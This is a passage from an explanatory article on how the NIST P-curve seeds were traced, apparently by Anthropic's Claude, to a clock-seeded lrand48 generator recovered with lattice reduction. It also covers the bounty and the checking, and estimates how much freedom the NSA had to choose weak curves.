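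Bernstein and Lange show how quickly such details multiply. If the message asked for money for two or three people in an office of twenty, there are 1,330 possible combinations of names. The request might be for a "raise" or a "bonus", which might be "big" or "enormous", and it might begin with "please" or end with "today". The options they list give about 110 million messages, before counting different ways to write each name. They found eight ways to write Bob Reiter's name, each with or without "Dr.", which takes the total past a billion.

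Trying a billion messages with 1,175 counters each takes about a trillion hashes. That is a small number for a modern computer, and the BADA55 search computed more than a hundred times as many in 7 hours. So if the searchers had known roughly what the message looked like, they should have found it quickly.

Bernstein and Lange hashed many inputs along the lines Solinas had suggested. After a while they gave up and moved their computers to "more productive projects". They heard of later attempts by others, apparently also unsuccessful.

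Each of these failures made the simplest versions of Solinas's story a little less likely at most, and none showed that he had made it up. The searchers might have had the wrong names, punctuation or hash function, and there was always another sentence to try. Weis pointed out that nobody knew how hard Solinas had looked, or how long the phrase was. The failures didn't support the story either, because someone who wanted to hide a search for weak curves could have invented a forgotten joke, and the searchers would still have found nothing.

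People also disagreed about what finding the sentence would mean. According to the podcast's episode page, nobody serious would worry about the seeds after that. Bernstein and Lange thought that finding it would provide no evidence of innocence. A saboteur looking for a one-in-a-billion weakness could hash a billion jokes as easily as a billion random numbers, and publish the joke that worked.

I think Bernstein and Lange are right about Scott's kind of search but overstate the general point. If the sentence had turned up, with a counter that stopped at the first usable curve, the NSA could have varied only the wording and format. A billion possible messages would give about 30 bits of freedom, too little for an attack that needs far more seeds. A short, obvious sentence would have been more reassuring than a long, peculiar one, because there are fewer short, obvious ones to choose from.

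### The bounty

On 5 October 2023 Valsorda offered a reward for the inputs that hash to the seeds of the five NIST prime curves. He hoped to attract password crackers, who had the right skills and might enjoy the challenge. He already trusted the curves and wanted to put the remaining fears to rest. He accepted that finding an English sentence behind the seeds would not completely rule out manipulation.

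The reward was $12,288, or $36,864 if the winner gave it to a US charity. Half would go to the first person to submit the input for at least one seed, and half to the first to submit all five. Any method was allowed, including guessing, tracking down former NSA employees or finding an old backup. The offer would lapse if the answer became public, and Valsorda promised six months' notice before cancelling or reducing it.

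Eleven people contributed: Amir Omidi, Chris Palmer, Colm MacCárthaigh, David Adrian, David Anderson, Jeff Hodges, Matthew Green, Matthew McPherrin, Paul Kehrer, Ryan Sleevi and a security blogger who writes as Soatok. Valsorda guaranteed the full amount himself.

He advised the searchers to also test their guesses against the seeds for the binary curves and the other examples in the ANSI standard. Matching these seeds earned no reward, but checking them took almost no extra work, and a match might reveal the pattern. He also suggested comparing only the first 16 of a seed's 20 bytes, because the NSA might have hashed the sentence once and then kept adding 1 to the result, which would normally change only the last few bytes.

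Bruce Schneier, who had warned ten years earlier about the NSA's influence on elliptic curve constants, shared news of the bounty and called it "a fun challenge" (Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*). Developers were proposing to add support for P-256 to the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and its users started a drive for more donations with the post *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*.

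Valsorda had warned that the second-hand recollections might be wrong in some details. When a team from Anthropic that included Weis claimed the bounty three years later, it turned out that the seeds were not hashes of a sentence or of anything else. Valsorda attributed Solinas's story to faulty memory.

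## How Claude traced the seeds to a generator started from the clock

Before October 2026, most people who looked for the origin of the seeds followed Solinas's recollection and hashed jokes about pay rises. Some Anthropic employees had tried this and found nothing, according to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), an explainer based on the company's account. Antipov (2026) writes in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* that Claude instead tried to work out what sort of code from the late 1990s could have left a visible mathematical trace in the published numbers.

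That approach could only work if the seeds were not hashes, because SHA-1 output looks random whatever the input. Many random number generators that programmers used in the 1990s were much cruder, and an outsider can sometimes recognise their output without knowing their starting values.

### A guess about 1990s software

Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used one of the generators in the C library of the time. C was a common language for this kind of software, and its library provides ready-made functions that any C program can call. The guess was reasonable because the ANSI procedure asked only for an arbitrary 160-bit string, which the designer would then hash and publish. The string did not need to be secret or hard to predict, so a programmer had little reason to use anything other than a library function.

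Several of these functions are linear congruential generators, which store a single number called the state. At each step, the generator multiplies the state by a fixed number, adds another fixed number, divides by a third, and replaces the state with the remainder. For example, a small generator that multiplies by 37, adds nothing, and keeps the last two digits would turn 58 into 46 (because 37 × 58 = 2,146), then 02, 74 and 38.

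Owen describes these generators as fine for simulations but weak for cryptography. They are weak because each state completely determines the next. In the tiny version, 46 always follows 58, so anyone who sees 58 followed by 47 knows that the numbers did not come from this generator.

Claude used this weakness to write a scanner that tested whether successive chunks of a seed looked like consecutive outputs of a C-library generator. The idea is the same as in the two-digit example, but the test is harder because real generators usually hide part of their state.

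### The zero bits

A 160-bit seed consists of five 32-bit words, and NIST printed the seeds that way, with eight hexadecimal digits to a word. Claude noticed that in some of the seeds every word began with a zero bit. The pattern is easy to see by eye, because the top bit of a word is zero exactly when its first hexadecimal digit is between 0 and 7. The seed for the binary curve B-233, for example, is

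74D59FF0 7F6B413D 0EA14B34 4B20A2DB 049B50C3

and its words begin with 7, 7, 0, 4 and 0. The seeds for B-283, B-409 and B-571 have the same property. The fifth binary seed, for B-163, does not, and neither does any of the five prime-curve seeds. The P-192 seed begins with a 3, but its second word begins with a C, and the other four prime-curve seeds fail on their very first digit.

Owen reports Anthropic's figure for the chance of this happening by accident as 1 in 5,810. The figure is easy to reproduce. If the bits are random, each word has a zero top bit half the time, so all five words do with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. NIST published ten seeds. The probability that exactly four of them pass is

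210 × (1/32)⁴ × (31/32)⁶ ≈ 0.0001655,

where 210 is the number of ways to choose four seeds out of ten. The probability that five or more pass is about 0.0000066. Together these come to 0.0001721, or 1 in 5,810. The match is close enough to leave little doubt that Anthropic was counting the chance of at least four passes in ten.

By itself this is a fairly weak clue. Someone searching ten numbers for unusual patterns could notice many, such as words that are all odd or bytes that never repeat. If a hundred equally rare patterns would have seemed just as striking, one of them would appear by chance about once in 58 tries.

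But this pattern also has an ordinary explanation. Some C functions, including lrand48, return random numbers of only 31 bits, and a 31-bit number stored in a 32-bit word always leaves the top bit zero. Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026) describes the zero bits as the signature by which Claude identified the generator. The zero bits narrowed the search to a short list of functions, but Claude could not have singled out lrand48 without further tests, since the C function random also returns 31-bit numbers.

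The clue was in the seeds that people cared about least, those of the binary curves, which the bounty did not cover.

### How lrand48, drand48 and srand48 work

The function lrand48 belongs to a family of C functions that share a single linear congruential generator. Its state is a 48-bit number x, and each call replaces x with

25214903917x + 11 (mod 2⁴⁸).

Taking the remainder modulo 2⁴⁸ means keeping the lowest 48 bits of the result. lrand48 then returns the top 31 bits of the new state and does not output the other 17.

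The designers had a good reason to hold back the low bits, which are the least random part of the state. The multiplier and the added 11 are both odd, so the lowest bit alternates between 0 and 1. The lowest two bits repeat every four steps, the lowest three every eight, and the lowest sixteen every 65,536. The top bits take far longer to repeat and look much more random.

A program sets the starting state with srand48. This function takes a 32-bit starting value t and puts it in the upper 32 bits of the state. It fills the lower 16 bits with a constant, 13,070, or 330E in hexadecimal. The starting state is therefore

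65,536t + 13,070.

Programmers who wanted different random numbers on each run commonly used the clock reading as the generator's starting value. On Unix systems, this reading is a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, which fits in 32 bits.

For P-256, the starting value was 871696354. srand48 turns this into the state 57,127,492,268,814, and the first call changes the state to 194,050,012,893,441. lrand48 would then return 1,480,484,107, which is the new state divided by 2¹⁷ with the fraction dropped.

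Valsorda describes the generator as drand48, while Anthropic calls it lrand48. These descriptions are consistent because both functions use the same state, update it by the same rule and take their starting value from srand48. They differ only in output format. drand48 divides the whole state by 2⁴⁸ and returns a fraction between 0 and 1, which in this example is about 0.6894.

Both functions give the same result when a program uses them to produce a single byte, a whole number from 0 to 255. The program can multiply drand48's fraction by 256 and drop what follows the decimal point, which gives 176. Or it can divide lrand48's number by 2²³ and drop the fraction, which also gives 176. Both calculations pick out the top eight bits of the state. The prime-curve seeds are made of such bytes, so we cannot tell from them which function the NSA's programmer called.

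### Recovering the state from single bytes

The prime-curve seeds lack the zero-bit pattern because their generator supplied them one byte at a time, with 20 calls for each 20-byte seed. A byte from the top of the state can begin with a 0 or a 1, so these seeds look ordinary.

This also made the hidden state harder to find. A full output of lrand48 leaves only 17 bits of the state unknown, so a computer can try all 131,072 possibilities in an instant and see which one leads to the next word. A single byte leaves 40 bits unknown, or about a trillion possibilities.

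The 20 bytes together still contain more than enough information to identify the state, since they provide 160 bits and the state has only 48. Once someone knows the state behind the first byte, the update rule determines the other 19 bytes. The remaining problem is finding that state efficiently.

Cryptographers call this the problem of the truncated linear congruential generator, and they have known how to solve it since the 1980s. Claude used a standard tool for it, the LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982. (Arjen Lenstra also wrote the software library to which Claude traced the base point of P-192.)

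LLL works on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Plotting each state of the two-digit generator against the next state gives a set of points, the first few of which are (1, 37), (2, 74) and (3, 11). Repeating this pattern every hundred units in both directions forms a slanted grid.

Now suppose that the generator shows only the first digit of each two-digit state. Someone sees 5 and then 4. The first state was in the fifties and the second in the forties, so the pair lies in a square on the plot. Finding the grid point inside that square gives the hidden digits.

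One way to search for a grid point in the square is to take the one nearest its middle, at about (55, 45). This requires a basis, which is two steps that can be combined to reach every grid point. The obvious basis is (1, 37) and (0, 100), because (1, 37) is one application of the rule and (0, 100) is one repetition of the pattern. Reaching (55, 45) takes 55 of the first step and −19.9 of the second. Only whole steps are possible, so −19.9 is rounded to −20, which gives (55, 35), a grid point outside the square.

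The basis is to blame. Its two steps are long and point in nearly the same direction, so a small rounding error can lead a long way off. LLL replaces them with better ones. Lecture slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university, give its goal as a new basis whose vectors are shorter and nearly at right angles. The main operation is to subtract from one step whatever whole-number multiple of another shortens it most. LLL also swaps steps when they are in an unhelpful order, and it repeats the two operations until neither helps. Here two subtractions are enough:

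1. (0, 100) − 3 × (1, 37) = (−3, −11)
2. (1, 37) + 3 × (−3, −11) = (−8, 4)

Reversing the direction of the first result gives the basis (3, 11) and (−8, 4), which describes exactly the same grid. With these steps, the middle of the square is 5.8 of the first and −4.7 of the second. Rounding to 6 and −5 leads to

6 × (3, 11) − 5 × (−8, 4) = (58, 46).

This point is inside the square, and it is the only grid point there. The hidden digits were 8 and 6.

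The real problem has the same structure in more dimensions, one for each byte used. LLL is still fast in ten or twenty dimensions, where simpler methods become slow. The 11 that the real generator adds at each step shifts the grid by a known amount, so it causes no difficulty. The method works on this kind of generator because each state is computed from the previous one by plain multiplication and addition, which produces a grid. If the generator had hashed its state with SHA-1 before output, there would have been no grid for LLL to use.

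To check a recovered state, one starts the generator from it and compares the next bytes with the published seed. Antipov reports that the recovered states reproduce all 160 bits, which practically excludes coincidence. There are 2⁴⁸ possible states and 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so a seed from an unrelated source would have about one chance in 2¹¹² of matching the output of any state. This evidence for the generator is far stronger than the 1 in 5,810 that suggested it, and it applies to each prime-curve seed separately.

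### Back to the clock

A recovered state shows where the generator was when it produced the seed. To find out where it had started, Claude ran it backwards.

A linear congruential generator is as easy to run backwards as forwards. In the two-digit version, multiplying by 73 undoes multiplying by 37, because 37 × 73 = 2,701, which ends in 01. The state before 46 is therefore 58, the last two digits of 73 × 46 = 3,358. Running the real generator back one step means subtracting 11 from the state, multiplying by 246154705703781 and keeping the lowest 48 bits.

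The generator has no built-in beginning, so Claude also needed a way to recognise where the program had started it. The srand48 function sets the lower 16 bits of the state to the constant 330E, so Claude stepped each state back until its lower 16 bits matched. The upper 32 bits were then the starting value.

Running the generator back from any state will produce 330E in the lower 16 bits within 65,536 steps, because those bits go through all their possible values in that many steps. The evidence is therefore in the upper 32 bits, which, read as a Unix timestamp, could stand for any second from 1970 to 2106. Claude traced ten prime-curve seeds, the five from NIST and five more from the ANSI standard, and all ten led to times between 15 May 1997 and 3 April 1998. That period is about 1/154 of the possible range, and it fits the account of Koblitz and Menezes, who date the NSA's offer to the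 committee to 1997.

The distance from each starting state to its published seed also fits. If the program tried one 20-byte candidate after another, that distance should be a multiple of 20 bytes, and in all ten cases it is. The P-224 seed came so late in its run that tracing the generator back to the start passes two other states ending in 330E, 9,428 and 74,964 bytes before the seed. Neither distance is a multiple of 20, so neither state can be where the run of candidates began.

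The ten seeds also share only six starting values, which would hardly ever happen with unrelated numbers. The seeds for P-192 and two ANSI curves of the same size lead back to the same second, and the seeds for the three ANSI curves over a 239-bit field lead back to another.

For P-256, the whole process went like this:

1. The program read the clock, which stood at 871696354. This is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
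2. It passed this number to srand48, which set the state to 57,127,492,268,814.
3. It drew 20 bytes, one per call, and tried them as a seed under the ANSI procedure.
4. When a candidate failed, the program drew the next 20 bytes and tried again.
5. After 1,841 candidates, or 36,820 bytes, it drew the 20 bytes that begin C49D3608. These were the 1,842nd candidate, and they became the seed of P-256.

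At the speed Izu and his colleagues reported in 1998 for slightly smaller curves, an ordinary PC would have checked this many candidates in roughly a day.

Valsorda published the starting values and positions for all five NIST prime curves, which are as follows in order of date:

| Curve | Starting value | Date and time (UTC) | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 863966734 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th |
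| P-521 | 871002724 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |
| P-256 | 871696354 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | 872952608 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
| P-224 | 891607927 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |

Judging by the times, someone seems to have started long jobs and left them to run. If the computer was at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland and its clock was right, the P-256 run began at 9:52 on a Friday evening, P-521 on a Thursday evening, P-192 on a Sunday morning and P-384 on a Saturday morning. P-224 began just before eight on a Friday morning, seven months after the others.

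The program sometimes kept running after its first success. The run that produced P-192 at the 139th candidate went on to produce the two ANSI curves of the same size, prime192v3 at the 5,228th and prime192v2 at the 6,013th. The standard lists those two in the opposite order, and nothing in the run shows why.

The reconstruction contains neither the sentence nor the counter that Solinas remembered, and the next candidate is the next 20 bytes from the generator. The SEC 2 standard's statement that the designer repeatedly selected a random seed now looks much more accurate than his memory.

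The P-256 run reached a usable curve at its 876th candidate, but the program continued past it. A designer who repeatedly selects a random seed until one works would have stopped there, so that description doesn't quite match what happened.

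## How the result was checked, and what it does not explain

The claim in Anthropic's post is easy to test. NIST published the seeds in 2000, so nobody can have changed them since to fit a theory. Owen notes that the post gives the starting values, each seed's position in its run and a short Python program that regenerates the seeds. Readers who distrust the program can write their own, because lrand48 and drand48 are part of POSIX, the common specification for Unix systems, and produce the same numbers on any machine that follows it.

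### Rerunning the generator

The P-192 seed comes earliest in its run, and checking it takes three steps:

1. Call srand48 with the starting value 863966734.
2. Draw 2,760 bytes and throw them away. These are the 138 candidates before the published one.
3. Draw 20 more bytes and compare them with the seed in NIST's standard, 3045AE6F C8422F64 ED579528 D38120EA E12196D5.

The P-224 seed takes the most work, at 140,520 bytes, but a computer still gets there in a fraction of a second.

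None of this involves elliptic curves. Valsorda's own program, written in Go, also puts each candidate through the ANSI procedure and reports which ones give a valid curve. The six runs contain 21,753 candidates up to their last published seeds. Counting points on that many curves was close to the limit of what anyone could do in 1997, but he says off-the-shelf software now does this in minutes.

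He had reason to be careful because he had guaranteed the bounty himself. Ten people from Anthropic claimed it on 15 October 2026, and one of them, Amir Omidi, had also contributed to the prize money. That connection hardly weakens the confirmation, because anyone can repeat the comparison, and a wrong starting value gives bytes that plainly do not match.

Valsorda's list covers the ten prime-curve seeds, five from NIST and five from the ANSI standard. It does not include the binary curves or the base points, so the evidence for those comes from Anthropic alone.

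### The odds of a coincidence

Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. If a seed can be any of the first 8,000 or so candidates in a run, which is about 2¹³ positions, a generator started from some clock reading in 1997 or 1998 can produce about 2³⁹ different seeds. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so a seed from an unrelated source would have about a 1 in 2¹²¹ chance of matching one of them, or 1 in 2.7 × 10³⁶.

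The two-year window makes little difference. Allowing every 32-bit starting value, from 1970 to 2106, only raises the probability of a chance match to about 1 in 2¹¹⁵. Even if Claude had also tried a million different generators and output formats before finding one that fitted, the probability for a single seed would still be about 1 in 2⁹⁵.

Counting the information the explanation needs supports the same point. Specifying a time takes about 26 bits, and a position about 13. The ten prime-curve seeds share six starting values, so six times and ten positions, about 286 bits in all, are enough to reproduce 1,600 bits of published seeds. Someone inventing this explanation after the fact would have needed over 1,300 bits of adjustable detail in the program, and a short program doesn't have room for that much.

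The match does not prove that a clock supplied the starting values. The srand48 function accepts any 32-bit number, so typing 871696354 by hand would have produced the same bytes. The evidence for a clock is that all six numbers, read as times, fall in the right eleven months.

### The usable curves that the program passed over

If the NSA's program had stopped at the first usable curve, each published seed would be the first in its run to pass the tests. This is true of P-192, P-384 and P-521. In the other runs, Valsorda found usable candidates that never appeared in any standard:

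| Run began (UTC) | Published seeds | Usable candidates passed over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997 | prime239v1 (2,185th), prime239v2 (2,320th), prime239v3 (3,048th) | 36th, 1,562nd, 2,491st, 2,682nd, 2,863rd |
| 18 May 1997 | P-192 (139th), prime192v3 (5,228th), prime192v2 (6,013th) | 2,198th, 5,405th |
| 8 August 1997 | P-521 (1,136th) | none |
| 16 August 1997 | P-256 (1,842nd) | 876th |
| 30 August 1997 | P-384 (2,688th) | none |
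| 3 April 1998 | P-224 (7,026th) | 777th, 1,485th, 5,736th |

Only ten of the 21 usable candidates became published seeds. Of the other 11, one was skipped for P-256, three for P-224 and seven in the two runs that produced the ANSI curves. According to Owen, Anthropic does not know why these candidates were skipped or whether anyone skipped them deliberately, but it thinks there were too few skips for the NSA to have been selecting weakened curves.

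The skips could also have misled a bounty hunter who had guessed the right generator and the right second. If they had stopped at the first usable P-256 curve, they would have missed the published seed by 966 candidates.

#### The rule about the length of n

The table already accounts for one rule that is not in the ANSI standard. Valsorda inferred that the program rejected a seed whenever n, the order of the curve, was longer in bits than the prime p. The toy curve with seventeen points would have failed this test, because its prime, 11, takes four binary digits (1011) and its order, 17, takes five (10001).

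On the real curves, the rule's effect depends on how close p is to a power of two. For P-192, Cook gives p as 2¹⁹² − 2⁶⁴ − 1, which is extremely close. The number of points can differ from p + 1 by up to about 2⁹⁷, so roughly half the curves over this field have more than 2¹⁹² points. The rule rejects all of these because their orders are 193 bits long. For P-256, p is smaller than 2²⁵⁶ by nearly 2²²⁴, while the number of points can differ from p + 1 by only about 2¹²⁹. The order therefore never has more than 256 bits, and the rule has no effect.

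Valsorda ruled out the simpler rule that the order n must be smaller than p, because the order of prime239v2 is larger than its p, though still below 2²³⁹.

He calls the bit-length rule "fairly clear", and the published curves allow a rough estimate of how strong the evidence for it is. The rule can make a difference for six of them (the three 192-bit curves, P-224, P-384 and P-521), and all six obey it. Without the rule, each would have had about an even chance of an order that was too long, so the chance of all six obeying it by luck is about 1 in 64. That is good evidence, but far weaker than the evidence for the generator. The rule also has a practical benefit, because with a 193-bit order the two halves of a P-192 signature would not always fit into 24 bytes each.

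A limit on the length of the order can't account for the eleven skips, because the candidates in the last column of the table all satisfy it. Six of them, the one for P-256 and the five from the run of 15 May, are over fields where the order can never be too long.

#### The explanations that Valsorda tried

Valsorda reports that he and others explored a number of explanations for the remaining skips and "found no good fit". He describes two.

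One possible explanation for the apparently skipped candidates is that the program used the same generator to produce the seeds and to test them. Tests of this kind often need random numbers. If the program drew them from the same stream, each test would have used up some bytes, and the next real candidate would have started further along. Some of the "candidates" in the reconstruction would then be bytes that the program never tried as seeds.

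His objection is that the gaps are not regular. Another difficulty is that every published seed starts a whole number of 20-byte blocks from the beginning of its run. The tests would therefore have had to use a multiple of 20 bytes in total before each seed, which would be odd unless they also drew their random numbers in 20-byte blocks.

The second explanation is a bug that made one of the algorithms return the wrong answer half the time. Such a bug is plausible in point-counting software from 1997, and ten published seeds out of 21 is about what it would produce. It must have rejected good curves but never accepted bad ones, because the published curves do have prime order. It could have gone unnoticed, since a program that wrongly rejects a good curve just runs for longer. But saying that the algorithm was wrong half the time mostly restates the pattern, and nobody has produced the program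 so that it can be checked for the fault.

Any more specific proposal would be easy to test, because it would have to accept the ten published seeds and reject the other eleven. A rule unrelated to the real reason would do this by chance about once in two million times.

### The binary curves

The seeds for four of the five binary curves, B-233, B-283, B-409 and B-571, were the ones with the telltale zero bits. Owen reports that their starting values, read as Unix timestamps, give dates in February 1984. The program can't have run then, because the procedure tests each seed with SHA-1, which the NSA introduced only in 1995.

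Doubling the four starting values gives timestamps that all fall on 17 April 1998, exactly two weeks after the P-224 run began. Anthropic suggests that the program may have halved the clock reading before passing it to srand48. A reading from that day is about 893 million. Half of that is about 446 million, which is a timestamp in late February 1984.

It is fairly safe to say that these starting values came from a clock. The four seeds agree with one another with or without the doubling, and four unrelated numbers from a range covering 136 years would hardly ever fall on the same day. What the program did to the clock reading before using it is less certain. Doubling a number because it gives a more sensible date deserves some suspicion, and the prime-curve runs show no sign of halving, even the one from two weeks earlier.

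Antipov writes that the researchers could not recover the starting value for B-163, so the origin of that curve's seed is as unclear as it was before October 2026. Valsorda says in a postscript that the Anthropic team worked out the seeds of the B-curves, but this is true of only four of them. He adds that nobody uses these curves, and since NIST deprecated all the binary curves in 2023, the missing starting value has little practical importance.

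### The base points

The seed fixes the coefficient b but not the base point G, and NIST published a base point for each curve without saying how the NSA chose it.

Owen reports that Claude traced the base points of six curves from May 1997 to the random number generator in FreeLIP, Arjen Lenstra's C library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. The two runs that month produced six published curves, P-192 and five from the ANSI standard. According to Anthropic, nobody had explained a NIST base point before. The code in its post regenerates all six base points, so readers can check them the same way as the seeds.

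The finding fits the rest of the reconstruction because it shows that the designers used a publicly available library for the base points, just as they used a standard C function for the seeds.

Antipov lists the base points of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 as still unexplained. These are the curves from August 1997 onwards, and the four prime curves that NIST still approves for new signatures. The explanation therefore covers only one NIST prime curve, P-192, which people have largely stopped using.

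For ECDSA this gap does not matter. NIST let users generate their own base points, and an attack that worked for only one of them could be turned into an attack on every other. The seventeen-point curve shows how. Suppose that someone has a secret way to find discrete logarithms, but only to the base W = (5, 1). A victim uses the ordinary base point G = (0, 1) and has the public key Q = (6, 10). The attacker proceeds as follows:

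1. Apply the secret method to G. The answer is 9, meaning that G = 9W.
2. Apply it to Q. The answer is 10, meaning that Q = 10W.
3. Divide 10 by 9 modulo 17. The result is 3, because 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 10.

The private key is 3, and the attacker has found it even though the victim never used W. A saboteur with such a method would have gained nothing by making W the official base point, and a user who switched to a different base point would have been no safer.

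## How much freedom the NSA had in choosing the curves

The NSA's chance of getting a weak curve by trying seeds depends on how many seeds it could choose from. A designer needs about 2ᵏ tries to find a curve with a weakness that affects one acceptable curve in 2ᵏ. If k is 10, a designer with 128 options has about a 12 percent chance of finding a weak curve, and a designer with two options has about a 0.2 percent chance. When there are far fewer than 2ᵏ options, losing one bit of freedom halves the options and roughly halves the chance.

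When a 160-bit seed was unexplained, the NSA could have chosen it from as many seeds as it had the computing power to test. People who trusted the curves therefore had to argue about the agency's computers, its motives and the kind of weakness that outside mathematicians would notice. Now that the seed generator is known, they can instead count the options the NSA had.

### A limit of about 30 bits

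Valsorda gives the NSA more freedom than it probably had and counts what that allows:

1. The NSA may pick any second in 1997 or 1998 as the starting value. That is 2 × 365 × 86,400 = 63,072,000 seconds, or 25.9 bits.
2. It may publish any of the first 16 candidates in the run that give a curve of prime order. That adds 4 bits.
3. Multiplying the two gives 1,009,152,000 options for each curve, or just under 30 bits.

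Sixteen is a generous number, because no published seed came later than eighth among the usable candidates in its run. The seed that came eighth belongs to the ANSI curve prime239v3.

If one acceptable curve in 2⁷⁰ were weak, a designer with these billion options would have about 1 chance in 1.2 trillion of finding a weak curve. If one in 2⁴⁰ were weak, the chance would be about 1 in 1,100. If one in 2²⁵ (about 34 million) were weak, the designer could expect about 30 weak curves among the billion and would almost certainly find one.

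Valsorda mainly addresses Bernstein and Lange's isogeny technique, which he writes is "completely rule[d] out" by the findings. The arithmetic supports this. For P-256, the technique needs 2⁶¹ prime-order curves from seeds to produce one expected match with the weak class. With only 2³⁰ curves from seeds, the expected number of matches drops to 2⁻³¹, or about 1 in 2 billion. To make up the difference, the NSA would have needed 2⁹² weak curves instead of 2⁶¹.

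Valsorda adds that 30 bits are too few for any NOBUS ("nobody but us") backdoor, a weakness that only its owner can exploit. This claim is broader, and the count supports it only if curves with such a backdoor are rare.

The exact dates matter little. All the runs began within eleven months, and limiting the NSA to that period would remove only about one bit of freedom. Allowing every starting value that srand48 accepts, which as timestamps run from 1970 to 2106, would raise the total to 36 bits.

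The generator also limits the number of possible seeds, regardless of the clock. Its state has 48 bits, so drawing 20 single bytes in a row can produce at most 2⁴⁸ different seeds, whatever the starting value and however long the run. For P-256, about one seed in 2⁸ gives an acceptable curve, which leaves at most about 2⁴⁰ curves. Koblitz and Menezes happened to allow the NSA the same number in their example. Even with 2⁴⁰ curves to choose from, the isogeny technique would have had only about a 1 in 2 million chance of working.

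### The count if the clock readings are honest

The 30-bit limit assumes that the NSA could choose its clock readings. If someone just started the program and it read the time itself, the NSA could choose only which usable curve from the run to publish.

A saboteur working down such a run would have stopped at the first weak curve. The usable candidates up to and including the published seed are therefore all the curves that this saboteur would have examined:

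| Curve | Usable candidates examined | Chance of a weak curve if 1 in 2⁴⁰ is weak | Chance if 1 in 2²⁵ is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 1 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 34 million |
| P-224 | 4 | 1 in 275 billion | 1 in 8.4 million |
| P-256 | 2 | 1 in 550 billion | 1 in 17 million |
| P-384 | 1 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 34 million |
| P-521 | 1 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 34 million |

The NSA had two options for P-256 and four for P-224, which makes eight possible sets of curves, or three bits of freedom. For the other three curves, it published the first usable result. Even if one curve in 2²⁵ were weak, the chance that any of the five is weak would be about 1 in 3.7 million.

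A saboteur willing to search longer could have gone further down each run and then returned to the best curve. But someone choosing freely from the first 16 usable curves in each run would have picked one of the first four in all five cases only about one time in a thousand.

### Whether the NSA could have shopped for a clock reading

Owen points out that someone could still deliberately choose a clock reading by trying many. A time that a saboteur picked from millions would look the same as the time when a programmer happened to press a key.

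Valsorda already accounts for this in his limit by assuming the NSA could have chosen any second in two years. The remaining question is how likely the agency is to have used this freedom.

The positions of the published seeds are evidence against a search for a weak curve. If the NSA had been looking for Scott's one-in-a-million weakness, and had used the C library's generator because it was convenient, a single computer drawing candidates from one run would typically have gone through hundreds of thousands of usable curves before finding a weak one. The P-256 seed gave the second usable curve in its run. If the NSA had split the search among a thousand computers, each started from its own clock, each would still have tested about a thousand usable curves. The weak curve would have been among the first two on its machine in only about one search in 500.

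A saboteur could have kept the positions early by restarting the program every few hours, since a PC of the time needed about three hours to find one usable curve. Jobs that restarted every night would have had the same effect without anyone intending it. So the early positions are evidence against a search through long runs, but they don't rule out a search through many short ones.

It is also hard to see why a saboteur who could have used any 160-bit string would have deliberately limited the search to clock readings, which reduced a practically unlimited number of options to a billion. The limit would make sense as preparation for a cover story, but nobody at the NSA ever told that story, and Solinas remembered a joke instead.

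If the computer was in Maryland, all six runs began between 7:52 a.m. and 9:52 p.m., which is slight evidence that a person was at the keyboard. Six random times would all fall between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. about once in eleven tries. A careful saboteur could also have kept to waking hours and lost less than one bit of freedom.

### The choice of generator and output format

Valsorda's count treats the program as fixed. The NSA could also have chosen a different library function, taken more bits from each call, changed the byte order or altered the clock reading before using it. In their "sabotage cost assessment", Bernstein and colleagues had used the BADA55 curves to show that such minor choices can add up to about 20 bits of freedom.

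Adding 20 bits to Valsorda's 30 gives 50, which would still have left the NSA only about a 1 in a million chance of finding a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in 2⁷⁰. In theory, it could have found one with a weakness that affects one curve in 2⁴⁰. But at the speed that Izu and his colleagues reported in 1998, a million PCs would have needed about 400 years to produce 2⁴⁰ usable curves of about this size. Purpose-built chips would have been faster.

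All ten prime-curve seeds come from the same generator in the same format, so the NSA could have chosen the format only once. A format that happened to give a weak P-256 would not have made P-384 any more likely to be weak. This objection is therefore strongest if the NSA wanted to weaken only one curve.

The seeds did not all use the same format. Four of the binary-curve seeds, apparently from April 1998, consist of whole 32-bit words, and their clock reading seems to have been halved. The difference could easily have come from someone editing a program between jobs, but a fair count of the NSA's freedom still has to allow a few bits for the choice of format.

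### The unexplained skips

Nobody knows why the program skipped some usable candidates. In principle, it could have been testing them for weakness, but it skipped so few that this is hard to believe.

The runs for the five NIST curves contain nine usable candidates, up to and including the published seeds. If the program rejected strong curves and kept weak ones, five of the nine were weak, so weak curves would have to be about as common as strong ones. Even if one curve in a hundred were weak, a saboteur would find five among the first nine only about once in 80 million tries. A weakness that common would also threaten most large collections of random curves, whoever made them.

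Anthropic also relies on the small number of skips, and the argument does not require anyone to know the rule.

It also counts against a theory more flattering to the NSA, that the agency silently threw out curves it knew how to break, just as it had quietly repaired its first SHA hash function. Across all six runs, the program skipped 11 of 21 usable candidates, so this theory too could be true only if about half of all acceptable curves were weak.

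### Weaknesses common enough to find

Valsorda's thirty-bit limit leaves about a billion usable curves. If one curve in a million had a weakness, as in Michael Scott's scenario, roughly a thousand of them would have it. So if the NSA tried different clock readings to choose a curve, it could still have carried out the search for a weak one that people originally suspected.

The computation needed would not necessarily have stopped the agency either. Finding a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in 2²⁵ would have taken only about 12,000 PCs running for a year, and Scott's one-in-a-million weakness would have taken far fewer.

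The best reply is Koblitz and Menezes's argument that outsiders would have noticed such a large class of weak curves. A weakness that the NSA could reach with 30 bits of freedom must affect a thousand times as many curves as the weakness in their example. Valsorda relied on this argument when he announced the bounty in 2023.

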